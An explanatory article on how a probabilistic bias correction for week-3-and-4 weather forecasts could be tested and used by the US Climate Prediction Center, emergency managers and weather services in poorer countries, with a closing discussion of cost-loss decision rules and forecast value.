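The US Climate Prediction Center, the part of the National Weather Service that issues outlooks beyond the first week, has not announced a test of PBC. It is indirectly connected to the work through its parent agency, NOAA, which helped run the Rodeo contest and later gave Flaspohler, Cohen and Mackey a grant that supported adaptive bias correction, as Mouatadid and colleagues acknowledge.

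### The US outlook, from model to map

On Fridays, the Climate Prediction Center issues a single outlook for weeks 3 and 4 combined. An outlook issued on 4 December 2026 covers 19 December to 1 January. One map gives the chance that the average temperature will be above or below normal, and another does the same for rainfall. The forecasters explain their reasoning in a written discussion.

| Stage | What happens now | What PBC would change |
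|---|---|---|
| Model runs | Several centres produce ensembles and hindcasts | Nothing |
| Correction | The service adjusts each model for its past errors | PBC makes the adjustment |
| Combination | Forecasters weigh the models and statistical evidence | They start from different probabilities |
| Publication | Forecasters finish the maps and write the discussion | Nothing, unless the service adds new maps |

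Correcting a forecast can matter as much as choosing the model. Weyn and colleagues describe a simple correction that ECMWF uses. It averages the model's error over 20 years of hindcasts for the same time of year and subtracts that average from the new forecast. In their test on the second half of 2023, Microsoft's AI ensemble had about 4% less error than ECMWF's uncorrected temperature forecasts in week 4. After correction, ECMWF's forecasts were about 3% better than Microsoft's, so a service that compared the two only before correction would have picked the less accurate one.

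PBC would need refitting for the US outlook. Guan and colleagues tested it on single weeks and five categories, while the US maps use a two-week average and two categories. The calculation is smaller with two categories because there is only one threshold. PBC would have to be trained on two-week averages, because the separate odds for weeks 3 and 4 don't determine the odds for the two weeks combined. The US period also starts about three days sooner after the forecast is issued than the first week in the published tests.

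Suppose, as an invented example, that an ensemble gives the area around Denver a 62% chance of a warmer-than-normal two weeks. In the past, the ensemble gave such outcomes an average chance of 56%, but they happened 53% of the time. Debias++ therefore lowers the forecast by that 3-point difference, to 59%. If Persistence++ gives 55%, PBC averages the two to get 57%. A forecaster compares that figure with other models' forecasts before deciding what to publish.

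PBC would probably change the rainfall map more than the temperature map. In a reliable two-category forecast, probabilities typically differ from 50% by half the square root of the skill. If the global results carried over to the US outlook, the typical probability of the favoured temperature category would rise from about 63–66% to about 65–69%. For rainfall, where debiased ECMWF had almost no skill, it would rise from near 50% to about 63%. The rainfall map might then show a favoured category in areas where it now shows none.

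The US outlook also draws on several models, each with its own errors. It is safer to correct each model separately before combining them, because an upgrade to one model then requires retraining only that model's correction. Guan and colleagues built MicroDuet's temperature forecast in that order and tested it in the live competition, but both of its parts start from ECMWF's ensemble, so they did not test a combination of corrected models from different centres. Microsoft says that the team's earlier method doubled or tripled the skill of both the US government's model and ECMWF's, but the gains that Mouatadid and colleagues published for ECMWF were smaller, at 40 to 90%. A US service should therefore measure the gain on its own models before promising any improvement.

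PBC can't replace the old correction everywhere. River models need rainfall amounts, which PBC's odds don't provide. A service can get those amounts with the old correction, which subtracts the average error from each forecast run. A service that supplies both products would have to maintain both corrections and be ready to explain why they sometimes disagree.

### Testing it before the public sees it

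The Climate Prediction Center has tested new forecast sources for this outlook before. R&D World's *New Weather Forecasting Model Could Help Advance NOAA’s 3-4 Week Outlooks* (2017) describes the Subseasonal Experiment, a two-year project led by Ben Kirtman of the University of Miami. The project gave the center weekly forecasts from models run by NOAA, NASA, the US Navy, Canada's environment ministry and the National Center for Atmospheric Research. Before that, the center had used one to three models for the outlook.

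The project also supplied hindcasts for 1999 to 2015 so that forecasters could learn each model's errors and compare the models on the same dates. The center planned to evaluate the live forecasts for a year before deciding whether to make the system, or any single model in it, operational. By that standard, a weather service would be unlikely to adopt PBC within two months of the *Nature* paper.

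In a similar trial of PBC, the service would produce two outlooks each week, one with PBC and one with its current method, publish the current version and score both. It should also score the finished map, because forecasters may already be correcting some of the same errors by hand. It should decide in advance what result would justify switching, so that supporters and sceptics can't each pick the region or season that favours their view.

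A year of live forecasts is too short to measure a small gain in skill. It yields 52 two-week outlooks, but each overlaps the next by a week, so they cover only about 26 separate two-week periods. Evidence of skill must therefore come mainly from past forecasts. The live year is more useful for checking whether the system meets its deadlines and handles missing files.

The service also has to choose which weather record to use to train and score PBC. Guan and colleagues trained it on the ERA5 reanalysis but say that another record could take its place. A country with a dense network of rain gauges may prefer its own gridded observations, especially in mountains, where a reanalysis can misplace rain. The record should reflect the weather that the service's users experience.

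The definition of "normal" needs the same care. PBC compares the coming week with the previous 20 years, while the US outlook uses the official averages for 1991 to 2020. Suppose the recent period is 0.4 °C warmer than the official one in some region, and two-week average temperatures there typically vary by 3 °C. A two-week period would then have about a 55% chance of being warmer than the official normal, even without a forecast. If the service published PBC's probabilities without changing the baseline, the error could be larger than the improvement from PBC.

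Upgrades to the weather model will interrupt the routine because ECMWF produces its hindcasts a few dates at a time, alongside its new forecasts. After an upgrade, the service will soon have 20 years of hindcasts for the current season, but it must wait a full year for the new version's hindcasts to cover every season. Debias++ uses only weeks near the target date, so it can switch to the new version early. Persistence++ learns from the whole year, so the service must either mix hindcasts from the old and new versions for a while or train on fewer weeks. The service should test both options on past upgrades.

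AI models need an additional check because their hindcasts may cover years they trained on. The standard correction helped Microsoft's ensemble only modestly, which Weyn and colleagues suggest was due to either this overlap or a smaller initial bias.

Finally, a weather service needs someone responsible for maintaining the code, because the public repository is in Mouatadid's personal GitHub account and its authors have other jobs. The service should keep its own copy, record which version produced each forecast, and rerun a few old forecasts after every change to check that the results still match. The researchers can help with the method, but duty forecasters shouldn't have to rely on them for urgent support.

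### What emergency managers receive

Emergency managers plan for disasters and coordinate the response, usually for a city, county or state. Most need a forecast they can interpret and a forecaster they can question, and have no reason to run PBC themselves.

They also can't usually turn a forecast into an official weather warning. In the United States, the National Weather Service issues weather watches and warnings, while state and local officials decide whether to open shelters or order evacuations. Some countries protect the weather service's role by law. In South Africa, for example, issuing a severe weather warning without the national service's permission is an offence. Adopting PBC would not change these responsibilities.

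For weeks 3 and 4, a US emergency office can consult the same two maps as everyone else. They show whether temperature and rainfall are more likely to be above or below normal, but a 60% chance of above-normal temperature doesn't distinguish a slightly mild fortnight from a dangerously hot one. Darker colours mean a higher probability, though a hurried reader could easily think they mean hotter or wetter weather. Blank areas mean that forecasters consider above-normal and below-normal conditions equally likely, not that they expect normal weather.

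Much of emergency managers' experience is with shorter-range forecasts. Scientific American's *Accurate Weather Forecasts 28 Days Out* gives examples of decisions based on forecasts up to a week ahead, including evacuating towns downwind of wildfires and preparing sandbags along rivers. These decisions require knowing where and roughly when the danger will occur, which an outlook for week 4 can't provide.

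Some people found even rudimentary outlooks worth reading. Rose, a forecast user whom Inside Science interviewed when the US outlooks were still experimental, already consulted them but wanted them issued more often and with probabilities for above- and below-normal conditions. "I do think there is value looking out to three weeks," Rose said. This is probably the view of an energy user, not an emergency manager, because the article discusses power units ahead of heat waves and cold snaps.

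### A form they can use

PBC could supply the chance of an unusually wet or warm week as well as a general lean. A weather service might present it to an emergency office like this, again with invented values:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Place and period | Eastern Oklahoma, 21–27 December |
| Event | Rainfall in the wettest fifth for the time of year, which here means more than 45 millimetres |
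| Forecast chance | 30% |
| Usual chance | 20% |
| Past reliability | When earlier forecasts gave 25–35%, the event followed 29% of the time |
| Next update | Thursday 10 December |

The forecast should include the usual chance of 20%, because 30% on its own looks reassuringly low. With both numbers, readers can see that the risk is 1.5 times normal but that the event still probably won't happen. The threshold in millimetres also matters because, in a dry season, a harmless drizzle may be enough to put a week in the wettest fifth.

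A service needs around 80 independent forecasts of "30%" to estimate how often the event happens to within about five percentage points. If one county receives two such forecasts a year, collecting that many would take 40 years. The service therefore has to pool hindcasts from many places in the region, and it should tell users that the reliability record is regional.

PBC can produce a new forecast every day, but publishing daily could cause confusion because two ensembles of 101 runs will give slightly different probabilities by chance, even if the outlook hasn't changed. With the regression weights used earlier for Oklahoma-style quintile forecasts of rainfall, chance would typically move a corrected forecast of around 30% by about five points, so a rise from 27% to 31% doesn't justify calling a meeting. One or two scheduled updates a week, with a sentence on whether the change is meaningful,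 would serve most offices better.

In their published tests, Guan and colleagues scored PBC's forecasts but did not examine whether officials understand the probabilities or make better decisions with them. A weather service could check this at little cost during its trial year by showing a draft of the forecast product to a group of emergency managers and asking what chance of a wet week it gives, what a blank area means and what they would do next. If several of them think it says a flood is coming, the product needs more work, even if its skill score is high.

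### Running it outside the weather service

Some organisations have good reasons to run PBC themselves. An electricity company may care about the average temperature across its service area, and a water agency about rainfall in the catchments above its reservoirs. Either could train PBC on its own measurements and choose the thresholds that matter to its operations. Many large utilities also employ meteorologists who can judge the output.

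Winn illustrates the need for earlier notice with the Texas power failure of February 2021, in which at least 246 people died. With more notice, energy officials might have brought in extra truckloads of natural gas. It is unclear whether a corrected forecast would have given a strong enough signal, but a company could make such preparations without issuing a public warning.

A typical emergency office has less to gain from running the code itself. It would have to process and check data every day to produce a forecast from much the same ensemble that the national service already uses. Buying a forecast or asking the service for a regional version takes less work. Its staff would also have little time to fix the code when a storm is approaching.

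Publishing a separate forecast creates another risk, because two correct statements can look contradictory. Suppose the national service gives a region a 58% chance of a warmer-than-normal week, while the state emergency office gives it a 26% chance of an unusually warm one. If temperatures follow a bell curve, the same forecast can produce both numbers, but a newspaper could report that the two agencies disagree about whether heat is likely. Different baselines or update times would also make the forecasts appear to disagree.

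Organisations that run PBC can reduce this risk by using the results only for internal planning, discussing large differences with the national service and directing the public to the service's official outlook. The service can help by publishing its corrected probabilities for every threshold as data, along with the maps. Utilities and state agencies could then extract the figures for their own areas, and far fewer would need to run the correction themselves.

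## Can less wealthy countries use it?

A weather service in a poorer country can almost certainly afford the computing for PBC. It is more likely to have trouble getting the ensemble on time, keeping staff who can maintain the program, and finding a rainfall record accurate enough to train the correction. A regional or global centre could do much of this work for it, and recent programmes in India and East Africa show some of what that requires.

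### The argument from cost

Guan and colleagues describe PBC as "a low-overhead strategy for meteorological centers", including those in "resource-constrained settings". The ensemble is the expensive part of a forecast, and ECMWF already produces one for the whole world. If a correction that runs in minutes can improve that ensemble everywhere, a small weather service gets much of the benefit without building its own model.

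They add that the evidence for subseasonal forecasts in poorer countries often comes from isolated case studies, each with its own custom processing. Their examples include studies of dry spells in Malawi and the start of the rains in East Africa. A standard tool would save the next weather service from having to develop its own processing. They single out the semi-arid parts of eastern and southern Africa, where rain outside the usual season can badly damage crops.

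Geography also helps, because many of the poorest countries are in the tropics, where the ensemble may contain more signal for PBC to recover. Slow influences such as El Niño and the Madden-Julian Oscillation act on rainfall more directly there, and Guan and colleagues note that ensembles most often do worse than climatology outside the tropics.

PBC is useful only to a weather service that already has a forecast to improve and people who use it. It saves money, but not on the main expenses of a service that lacks rain gauges or a reliable internet connection.

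### Stations, forecasts and warnings

The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the UN agency for weather, asks its members to run a surface station at least every 200 kilometres on land. At that spacing, there is one station for about every 40,000 square kilometres, while a PBC grid cell near the equator covers about 28,000. A country that exactly met the standard would therefore have fewer than one station per cell. When UN agencies set up a fund for these stations in 2022, the least developed countries and small island states were supplying less than a tenth of the required observations.

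Warning systems are also incomplete. In a count published in 2025 by the WMO and the UN's disaster-reduction office, 119 countries, about 60%, reported having an early-warning system for several kinds of hazard. Governments report this themselves, and a country with a system may not reach everyone with its warnings or issue forecasts for weeks 3 and 4.

Computing is one obstacle for less wealthy countries. Remete writes that many WMO members suffer heavily from climate change but have limited access to computing capacity. PBC and AI weather models both help with that shortage.

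A report on forecasting and health by the University of Chicago's Institute for Climate and Sustainable Growth suggests that computing is not the only obstacle, and perhaps not the largest. The Rockefeller Foundation, which funded the report, summarised it in September in *New Report Warns AI Could Close a 70-Year Gap in Weather Forecasting* (2026). For decades, a reliable forecast required a supercomputer costing around $100 million. A trained AI model now produces a ten-day forecast in minutes on one chip. Yet the report warns that, without deliberate action, AI forecasting will leave out the same populations that conventional forecasting did.

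According to WMO figures from 2023, 81% of national weather services said they provided climate services for health, but only 23% of health ministries ran a disease surveillance system that used weather information. The two percentages cover different institutions, so the gap between them doesn't measure exactly how many forecasts go unused, but it suggests that a lot of weather information never enters the health system's routine work.

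The report attributes this partly to the design of the forecasts. Forecasters can't design them around health authorities' needs until those authorities say which decisions they need weather information for, and how far ahead. In an exercise in Nigeria, participants from several sectors listed preparations that nearly all needed weeks of notice, but the forecast products they asked for did not give that much.

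The report identifies two to four weeks as one of the useful forecast ranges, and as the one that has received the least investment. With that notice, a health system could position staff and supplies before a spell of heat, and a malaria programme could time its spraying to the weather instead of a fixed calendar. PBC covers part of this range, although the published tests start at day 19. The report comes from researchers at the university that also led the forecasting for India's monsoon programme, so they have a professional interest in this kind of investment.

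### Skill in Africa, South Asia and Latin America

Guan and colleagues divided the world into rectangular regions and found that PBC raised the skill of both raw and debiased ECMWF forecasts across them, though not every regional gain was statistically significant against both forecasts. The regional result is weaker than the global one, as expected when the same nine years of data are split into smaller pieces.

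The global map gives a rough lower limit on how much of a region got better rainfall forecasts from PBC. PBC beat debiased ECMWF in 98% of grid cells, so it failed to do so in about 200 of the roughly 10,000 land cells. Judging by area, Africa has about 1,100 cells, Latin America about 750 and South Asia about 200. Even if all the failures were in Africa, PBC would have improved the forecast in roughly four-fifths of the continent. If they were all in Latin America, it would have improved the forecast in almost three-quarters of that region.

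The calculation guarantees no improvement for South Asia, because all 200 failures could be there. This is very unlikely, but a global percentage can't rule it out. For temperature, PBC improved 91 to 92% of cells, which guarantees little even for Africa.

The forecast for a cell may improve and still be poor. If PBC raises a cell's skill from −0.04 to −0.01, the cell counts as a success, though the service would do better to publish climatology.

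A country should therefore calculate its own score. The formula is the same as for the globe, except that it adds up the errors over all weeks for one cell instead of over all cells. But a single country has far less data. For example, the October-to-December rains provide about 117 separate weeks in nine years for one cell in Kenya. If the true skill there were 0.07, the measured skill could fall anywhere from about −0.01 to 0.15 by chance. Pooling Kenya's 20 or so cells narrows that range, but less than 20 times as much independent data would, because neighbouring cells often get wet in the same week.

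The service could get a larger sample from the 20 years of hindcasts by leaving out each year in turn, fitting the correction to the other years, and scoring the forecast for the year left out. It would still have to decide what to score the forecasts against.

### When the truth data are wrong

PBC is trained to match ERA5, and Guan and colleagues also score it against ERA5. The AI Weather Quest used a near-real-time version of the same record, so MicroDuet's win there isn't an independent check.

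For temperature and pressure, ERA5 uses many kinds of observations and is usually a reasonable guide, though less so in mountains and where stations are few. Its rainfall data are less reliable. Over most of the world, they come from short runs of a weather model that starts from observed winds, temperatures and humidity, rather than from rain gauges. *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (2026), an evaluation of AI models for the Indian monsoon, lists the known shortcomings of ERA5 rainfall as a concern because most such models train on it.

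Some errors in ERA5 do PBC no harm. Suppose ERA5 makes every week in a cell 30% too wet. Its quintile thresholds are then 30% too high as well, and every week stays in the correct fifth. Because PBC predicts only which fifth a week will fall into, it needs ERA5 to rank the weeks correctly and doesn't need the right number of millimetres. (A user who converts the thresholds back into millimetres will still get the wrong figures.)

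Errors in the ranking are more serious. If only 60% of the weeks that ERA5 puts in the wettest fifth really belong there, then 10% of the other weeks must belong there too, because the wettest fifth contains 20% of all weeks. If PBC then gives a 30% chance that a week will fall in ERA5's wettest fifth, the chance that it will really be that wet depends on why ERA5 misranked weeks.

One possibility is that ERA5 misses local storms that no global model can see. The forecast then says nothing about those storms either, and the real chance is:

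0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.10 = 0.25

This can leave a forecast that looked useful against ERA5 with no skill against real rainfall. If the real chance is 25%, a forecast of 30% has an average squared error of 0.19, the same as climatology's forecast of 20%. If the service refitted PBC to accurate rainfall data, the corrected forecast would be 25% and would regain a little skill.

Alternatively, the ensemble may predict the real weather well, but ERA5 records it with random errors that make the forecast look worse than it is. With the same 60% and 10%, the real chance of a very wet week would be 40%, and PBC's forecast would be too cautious.

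Most places probably have some of each. The tests may also overrate ECMWF's forecasts, because ERA5 comes from an earlier version of ECMWF's own model. If both versions produce rain too readily in humid air, both will show rain in some weeks when the ground stayed dry, and the tests will count those forecasts as correct. Only a comparison with gauges or an independent satellite record can show which effect is larger in a given country.

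ERA5 can also change over time as satellites are launched and retired and stations close. If a new instrument made ERA5 slightly drier in some region from 2015, recent weeks would seem dry compared with the previous 20 years. Debias++ would learn this false drying trend just as it learns a real warming trend.

### Rainfall records that could replace ERA5

A service can train PBC on a record other than ERA5 with little change to the code, but that record should go back about 40 years, and new data have to arrive within days for Persistence++.

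| Record | What it contains | Starts | Main difficulty for PBC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHIRPS | Satellite cloud temperatures combined with gauges, for most land outside the high latitudes | 1981 | Few gauges in some regions, and the final version arrives weeks late |
| TAMSAT | Satellite estimates for Africa, calibrated with gauges | 1983 | Infers rain from cold cloud tops, so it can miss rain from warmer clouds |
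| IMERG | NASA's combination of several satellites | 1998 | Too short for the full method |
| ENACTS | A national service's own gauges combined with satellite or reanalysis data | Varies | The service must digitise and check its station archive |
| India's gridded gauge record | Daily gauge measurements | 1901 | Covers only India |

CHIRPS is probably the easiest first choice for a service outside India. Its record is long enough, it is free, and a preliminary version arrives a few days after each five-day period. A service with data from many gauges that it has never shared internationally could do better with an ENACTS record, because global datasets don't contain those measurements.

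Shorter records can still be useful. When Persistence++ lacks some of the past years for its climatology, it fills them in with the standard value, such as 0.80 at threshold 4. A service would still need to set the thresholds, but it could calculate one fixed set from all the years it has, at the loss of some of the adjustment for a changing climate. That trade-off might be worthwhile with IMERG in places where gauges have almost disappeared.

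A weather service whose gauge record is too short or too patchy to train PBC can still use the record to check PBC's forecasts. It could train PBC on ERA5, collect a few hundred past forecasts, and count how often rainfall was in the wettest fifth of the gauge record when PBC gave that a chance of about 30%. If it happened close to 20% of the time, the rainfall forecasts aren't ready for use in that country.

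### India's monsoon messages

In the summer of 2025, India's agriculture ministry sent 38 million farmers AI forecasts of when the monsoon would start where they lived. The forecasts came up to four weeks before the rain, according to the University of Chicago's *Artificial intelligence is helping Indian farmers adapt to climate change*. Farmers decide when to plant, what to plant and how much based on when the rains start.

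The forecasts used two global models, ECMWF's AIFS and Google's NeuralGCM (Precision Development, *Scaling farmers' access to accurate, timely, and relevant weather forecasts*). NeuralGCM combines physics-based modelling with machine learning (Graham and Hoyer, 2025, *How AI is helping 38 million farmers with advance weather predictions*). Neither model was built to predict the monsoon's arrival. Developers usually train such models to reduce their average error over the whole globe, in steps of less than a day. The researchers therefore tested several models on the monsoon's arrival, the event farmers cared about, then chose these two and blended their forecasts into probabilities for each locality.

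Precision Development, a non-profit that advises farmers by phone, led the design of the messages and tested them with farmers (Precision Development, 2025). The ministry then sent them by text in 13 states through m-Kisan, its existing messaging platform.

The 2025 season was a good test because the monsoon didn't follow its usual pattern. The University of Chicago says that the system predicted the onset up to a month ahead and identified an unusual dry spell as the rains moved across the country. But a single season, like a single good week-4 forecast, is too little evidence to show how reliable the forecasts are.

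The ministry reported that 31 to 52% of farmers surveyed by telephone in Madhya Pradesh and Bihar had changed their planting decisions, for example by preparing land or sowing at a different time. The surveys relied on farmers' own accounts and had no comparison group, and farmers who changed their plans did not necessarily earn more. The university also cites its own earlier research, in which month-ahead forecasts nearly doubled farmers' annual incomes, but that research did not measure the effect of the 2025 messages.

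The programme's cost is easy to underestimate because Google and ECMWF had already paid to develop the models, and the ministry could already text tens of millions of farmers. A country copying the programme would get the models cheaply but might have to pay for phone numbers, translation, message testing and a help line. Hassanzadeh, one of the project's researchers, told SciDev.Net in *India's AI monsoon predictions inspire investment* that expansion needs time and money for testing, as well as resources to produce forecasts in real time and distribute them "at large scales".

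A University of Chicago team has won a $250,000 seed grant from the Laude Institute, which backs computer science research, according to the university's *UChicago team wins funding to develop AI weather forecasts for underserved areas*. The team will build tests that let countries compare AI forecasts using their own local data. The grant is one of eight, and each team is competing for $10 million to run a laboratory for three to five years.

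PBC could not do this job without further work. Farmers received the odds of when the rains would begin, which depends on the order of wet and dry days, while PBC gives the odds for one week's total rainfall. A week can be wet because the monsoon has arrived or because of a single storm followed by two dry weeks that kill the seedlings. PBC's code can be adapted to other yes-or-no events, but somebody would have to define the onset of the rains, build the historical record and test the result.

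India is also far from typical of less wealthy countries. Its weather service has its own supercomputers, thousands of gauges and rainfall records going back more than a century. Kenya or Bolivia could copy the researchers' method of choosing models more easily than they could match the data used to choose them.

### East Africa's regional centre

ICPAC, the climate centre of an East African group of states, is more like most small services. It is based in Nairobi and serves eleven countries, from Sudan to Tanzania, with roughly 400 million people. Its main users are the national weather services and other organisations in those countries, so the population is a poor measure of how many people see its forecasts.

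ICPAC had long produced seasonal outlooks for the region. To add forecasts for the coming weeks, it needed current ensemble forecasts, but the S2S research archive released them after a three-week delay. In November 2019 the archive's organisers began a pilot that gave selected groups immediate access. ICPAC took part through African SWIFT, a research programme with partner weather services and universities in Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria and Senegal. The British government funded the programme from its aid budget.

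During the project's trials, forecasters turned the ensembles into weekly rainfall outlooks and discussed them with people working in farming, energy and disaster management. These users could say which maps confused them and what they needed instead. According to the Rockefeller-supported report, this kind of conversation is missing between forecasters and health officials.

The measured results are mostly about the forecasts themselves. ECMWF's rainfall forecasts tend to be more skillful in East Africa than elsewhere on the continent, especially for the October to December rains, which El Niño and the Indian Ocean strongly influence. Skill falls sharply after the second week, and the ensembles are overconfident. Persistence++ can correct overconfidence, so East Africa looks like one of the better places to try PBC.

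There is much less evidence about crops saved or damage avoided. The forecasts that gave advance warning of Kenya's 2018 floods came before the pilot and concern only one event.

ICPAC's experience also shows the weakness of relying on research grants, which are temporary. African SWIFT ended in 2022, but a forecast service has to pay for data, staff and repairs every year. PBC lowers these running costs but does not eliminate them.

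### Who should run it?

A country could run PBC itself, share a regional centre's version, or use corrected forecasts that a global centre publishes for everyone. All three depend on ECMWF or another large centre for the ensemble forecasts.

| | National service | Regional centre | Global centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff for eleven countries | About 22, part-time | 2 or 3 | No extra staff in each country |
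| Rainfall record for training | The country's own gauges | Satellite data and shared gauges | Probably ERA5 |
| Who can change the thresholds | The service | The centre, on request | The global centre |
| If the program fails | One country loses its forecast | The whole region does | Everyone does |
| Main weakness | Trained staff may leave | Funding and data sharing | Poor fit to local rainfall |

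The staff figures are based on two people for each installation. That is a lot of people to assign to one product in a service with only a few forecasters.

A national weather service that trains its own PBC correction can choose the crop calendar and rainfall threshold, fix errors without waiting for another institution, and keep control of its station data, which some services sell or are reluctant to share. It can also build expertise among its own staff. Lucy Mtilatila, who directs Malawi's weather service, said of its pilot with AI models that "the capacity and knowledge remain with us". But Malawi had years of Norwegian support, so other services are unlikely to build the same skills in a few months.

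A global service would be the fastest to set up because ECMWF already has the ensemble and the hindcasts and, as Snell reports, publishes charts from AIFS-SUBS. Correcting its main ensemble for the whole world would add minutes of computing a day. For a country like Kenya, a forecast of one variable at one lead time is about 80 probabilities, few enough to send by email.

A global centre would probably use the same rainfall record, ERA5, everywhere, and ERA5 is least certain in the countries that most need help. The centre's rainfall forecasts would therefore need checking against local data before use. Its corrected temperature forecasts would be reasonable to use almost anywhere.

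Most poorer countries would probably do best if ECMWF, regional centres and national weather services shared the work. ECMWF would publish corrected forecasts for everyone, together with the weekly values from each ensemble run and hindcast. Regional centres such as ICPAC would use those values to refit the rainfall correction to CHIRPS or shared gauge data, and score it separately for each country and rainy season. National services would decide whether the result is good enough to publish and, if so, issue it under their own name with an explanation in local languages. Countries with strong weather services and long records, such as India and Brazil, could do the refitting and scoring themselves.

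To refit the correction, regional centres would need ECMWF to deliver the individual forecast runs promptly and at a price they can afford, since maps and finished probabilities aren't enough. They would also need someone to pay their staff after the first research grant ends. Both costs are small compared with that of a supercomputer, but small recurring costs are often harder to get funded than a new machine.

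## When is a forecast weeks ahead worth acting on?

Acting on a forecast pays, on average, when the event's probability exceeds the cost of acting divided by the loss that acting would prevent. Forecasts for weeks 3 and 4 rarely change the probability much, so they mostly affect decisions where it was already near that threshold. They suit cheap steps that people can still reverse when a better forecast arrives.

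### The cost-loss rule

Suppose a road contractor has a job planned for about three weeks from now. If that week's rainfall is in the wettest fifth for the time of year, the crews will stand idle and the contractor will lose $100,000. Moving the job costs $25,000 and avoids the whole loss.

Let p be the probability of the wet week, C the cost of moving the job and L the loss that moving it would prevent. Moving costs C whatever the weather does. Leaving the job in place costs L if the week is wet and nothing otherwise, which averages p × L. So moving is cheaper when:

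p × L > C, or p > C ÷ L

The cost-loss ratio, C ÷ L, is 0.25 here. At the usual 20% chance, moving the job saves an average of $20,000 but costs $25,000, so the contractor should not move it. At 27%, the chance PBC gave in the earlier rainfall example, moving saves an average of $27,000, which leaves an expected gain of $2,000 after the cost.

The forecast changes the decision only for people with ratios between 0.20 and 0.27. Regardless of the forecast, people with lower ratios should protect themselves every time and people with higher ratios should do nothing. Forecasts of lower risk than usual are also useful. If the chance falls to 12%, someone with a ratio of 0.15 can skip a precaution they would normally take.

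The correction changes the decision for even fewer people. In that example, the uncorrected ensemble gave a 30% chance, so the contractor would have moved the job with or without PBC. Only someone with a ratio between 0.27 and 0.30 would have acted on the uncorrected forecast but not on the corrected one.

For emergency managers, p is difficult to estimate because it must be the probability of damage, which PBC does not provide. A wet week always costs this contractor money, but most wet weeks don't cause a flood. If one in ten does, a 27% chance of a wet week means only about a 3% chance of flood damage, which is far too low to justify an action with a ratio of 0.25.

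### How much a modest forecast is worth

NOAA's *Economic Value of Weather Forecasts* uses a simple cost-loss model of this kind and describes economic benefit as arguably the ultimate measure of a forecast's usefulness. Researchers often express that benefit as a share of what a perfect forecast would save, a measure called relative or potential economic value.

A rough calculation shows how it depends on the user. Take reliable forecasts of the wettest fifth with a skill of 0.05. Their probabilities typically differ from 20% by about nine percentage points. If they follow a bell curve and the loss at stake is $100,000, the average gain over the best fixed policy is:

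| Cost-loss ratio | Best policy without a forecast | Average gain per forecast | Share of a perfect forecast's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Always act | $590 | 7% |
| 0.20 | Either | $3,570 | 22% |
| 0.25 | Never act | $1,610 | 11% |
| 0.40 | Never act | $40 | 0.3% |

People gain most from the forecasts when their ratio is close to the event's usual frequency, because a small change in the odds is then enough to change their decision. At a ratio of 0.40, the same forecasts are almost worthless.

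Dangerous weather occurs less often than one week in five, so forecasts of it help with decisions about less expensive actions, relative to the loss they prevent. If a forecast raises the chance of dangerous weather in a given week from 5% to 12%, it changes only decisions about actions that cost between 5% and 12% of the loss they would prevent. An action that costs a tenth of the loss becomes worthwhile, but one that costs a quarter still does not.

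### Wrong 73 times in 100

When the forecast chance of a wet week is 27%, the week is not wet 73 times in 100. A contractor who moved 100 jobs at that probability would spend $2.5 million to avoid about $2.7 million in losses, and $1.8 million of that would be spent on weeks that turned out not to be wet.

A small gain also takes a long time to show. If the weeks are independent, there is about a 20% chance that the first five moves are all unnecessary. After ten moves, the contractor has a 47% chance of having lost money overall, and after 100 moves, the chance is still nearly 30%, even though every decision was correct. A manager who reviews the policy after one bad year will probably cancel it.

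A national fund can spread these costs over many places and years, but a town may have money for only one action per season. If it acts on a 27% chance in October, it may have nothing left if the chance rises to 45% in November. The cost-loss rule doesn't account for this because it assumes that people care only about the average result. Laugesen, Thyer and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible forecast value metric suitable for a wide range of decisions*, criticise the usual measure of forecast value for making that assumption and for covering only yes-or-no decisions. They propose an alternative based on expected utility theory, which can account for a user's attitude to risk, and apply it to subseasonal forecasts of river flow. For example, a farmer who would be ruined by one flood may sensibly act at a probability below the cost-loss ratio.

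Unnecessary actions can also reduce trust. Suppose an emergency office's plan has the same costs as the contractor's but depends on residents cooperating. If fewer respond after several false alarms and the plan prevents $92,000 of losses instead of $100,000, acting on a 27% chance no longer pays. *Assessing the real-world economic value of weather forecasts under compounding extremes* proposes accounting for this effect with a penalty for declining trust after repeated false alarms, and applies the method to cities exposed to weather hazards. The penalty is a modeling assumption and was not measured from residents' behavior.

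An office can limit the damage by keeping early steps internal. Checking equipment takes staff time but doesn't reduce public trust, whereas holding a press conference about a flood that probably won't happen does. Publishing the 27% together with the 73% also helps, because a dry week then doesn't contradict the forecast.

### Forecast errors and deaths

Better evidence exists on the deaths that wrong forecasts cause, but it comes from forecasts one day ahead. *Weather forecasts become more important for reducing mortality as the climate warms* (Shrader, Thies and colleagues, 2026) compared death rates in US counties from 2004 to 2022 with the temperatures that the National Weather Service had forecast the day before and the temperatures that followed.

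The study relies on the fact that forecasts can be more accurate for one day than for another equally hot day. The death records are monthly, so the researchers added up the effects of each day's temperature and forecast error over the month. They controlled for differences between counties and seasons, long-term trends, rainfall, and anything that affected a whole state in a given month. They treat the remaining forecast errors as close to random, but the result is causal only if those errors don't tend to coincide with some other deadly feature of the weather.

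On hot days, forecasts that were too cool were especially deadly, while forecasts that were too warm had no significant effect on deaths. On the coldest days, the dangerous forecasts were those that were too warm. On mild days, errors in either direction made no significant difference. *Fatal Errors*, an earlier paper by Shrader, Bakkensen and Lemoine, found the same imbalance. Forecasts that were too mild raised mortality, but forecasts that were too extreme did not lower it, so the two kinds of error don't cancel out and more accurate forecasts save lives.

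Expecting a hotter day than the one that came did not measurably raise deaths, which is mildly reassuring about false alarms. But the study measured only deaths, not financial costs or inconvenience, and it did not track whether people stop heeding forecasts after repeated false alarms.

To estimate what better forecasts could achieve, Shrader and colleagues surveyed 48 US meteorologists, 11 of whom gave usable figures for future accuracy. The median expert expected errors to halve by 2100. In today's climate, that improvement would save around 2,000 lives a year, based on the US population of 2004. If progress nearly stopped, the figure would be about 500. With 2.7 °C of further warming in the United States, the difference between the two scenarios grows to 2,600 lives a year, which the researchers value at more than $30 billion a year by 2100.

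Guan and colleagues cite this paper when they write that their improvements could "reduce needless deaths and save economies billions of dollars". The paper supports the general point that accurate forecasts save lives, but its results can't be used to estimate the benefits of PBC. About 90% of the day-ahead errors in the study were smaller than 2 °C, so people knew fairly precisely how hot the next day would be and could move a run to the early morning or keep an older relative indoors that afternoon. A 27% chance of an unusually warm week next month is too imprecise for decisions like these.

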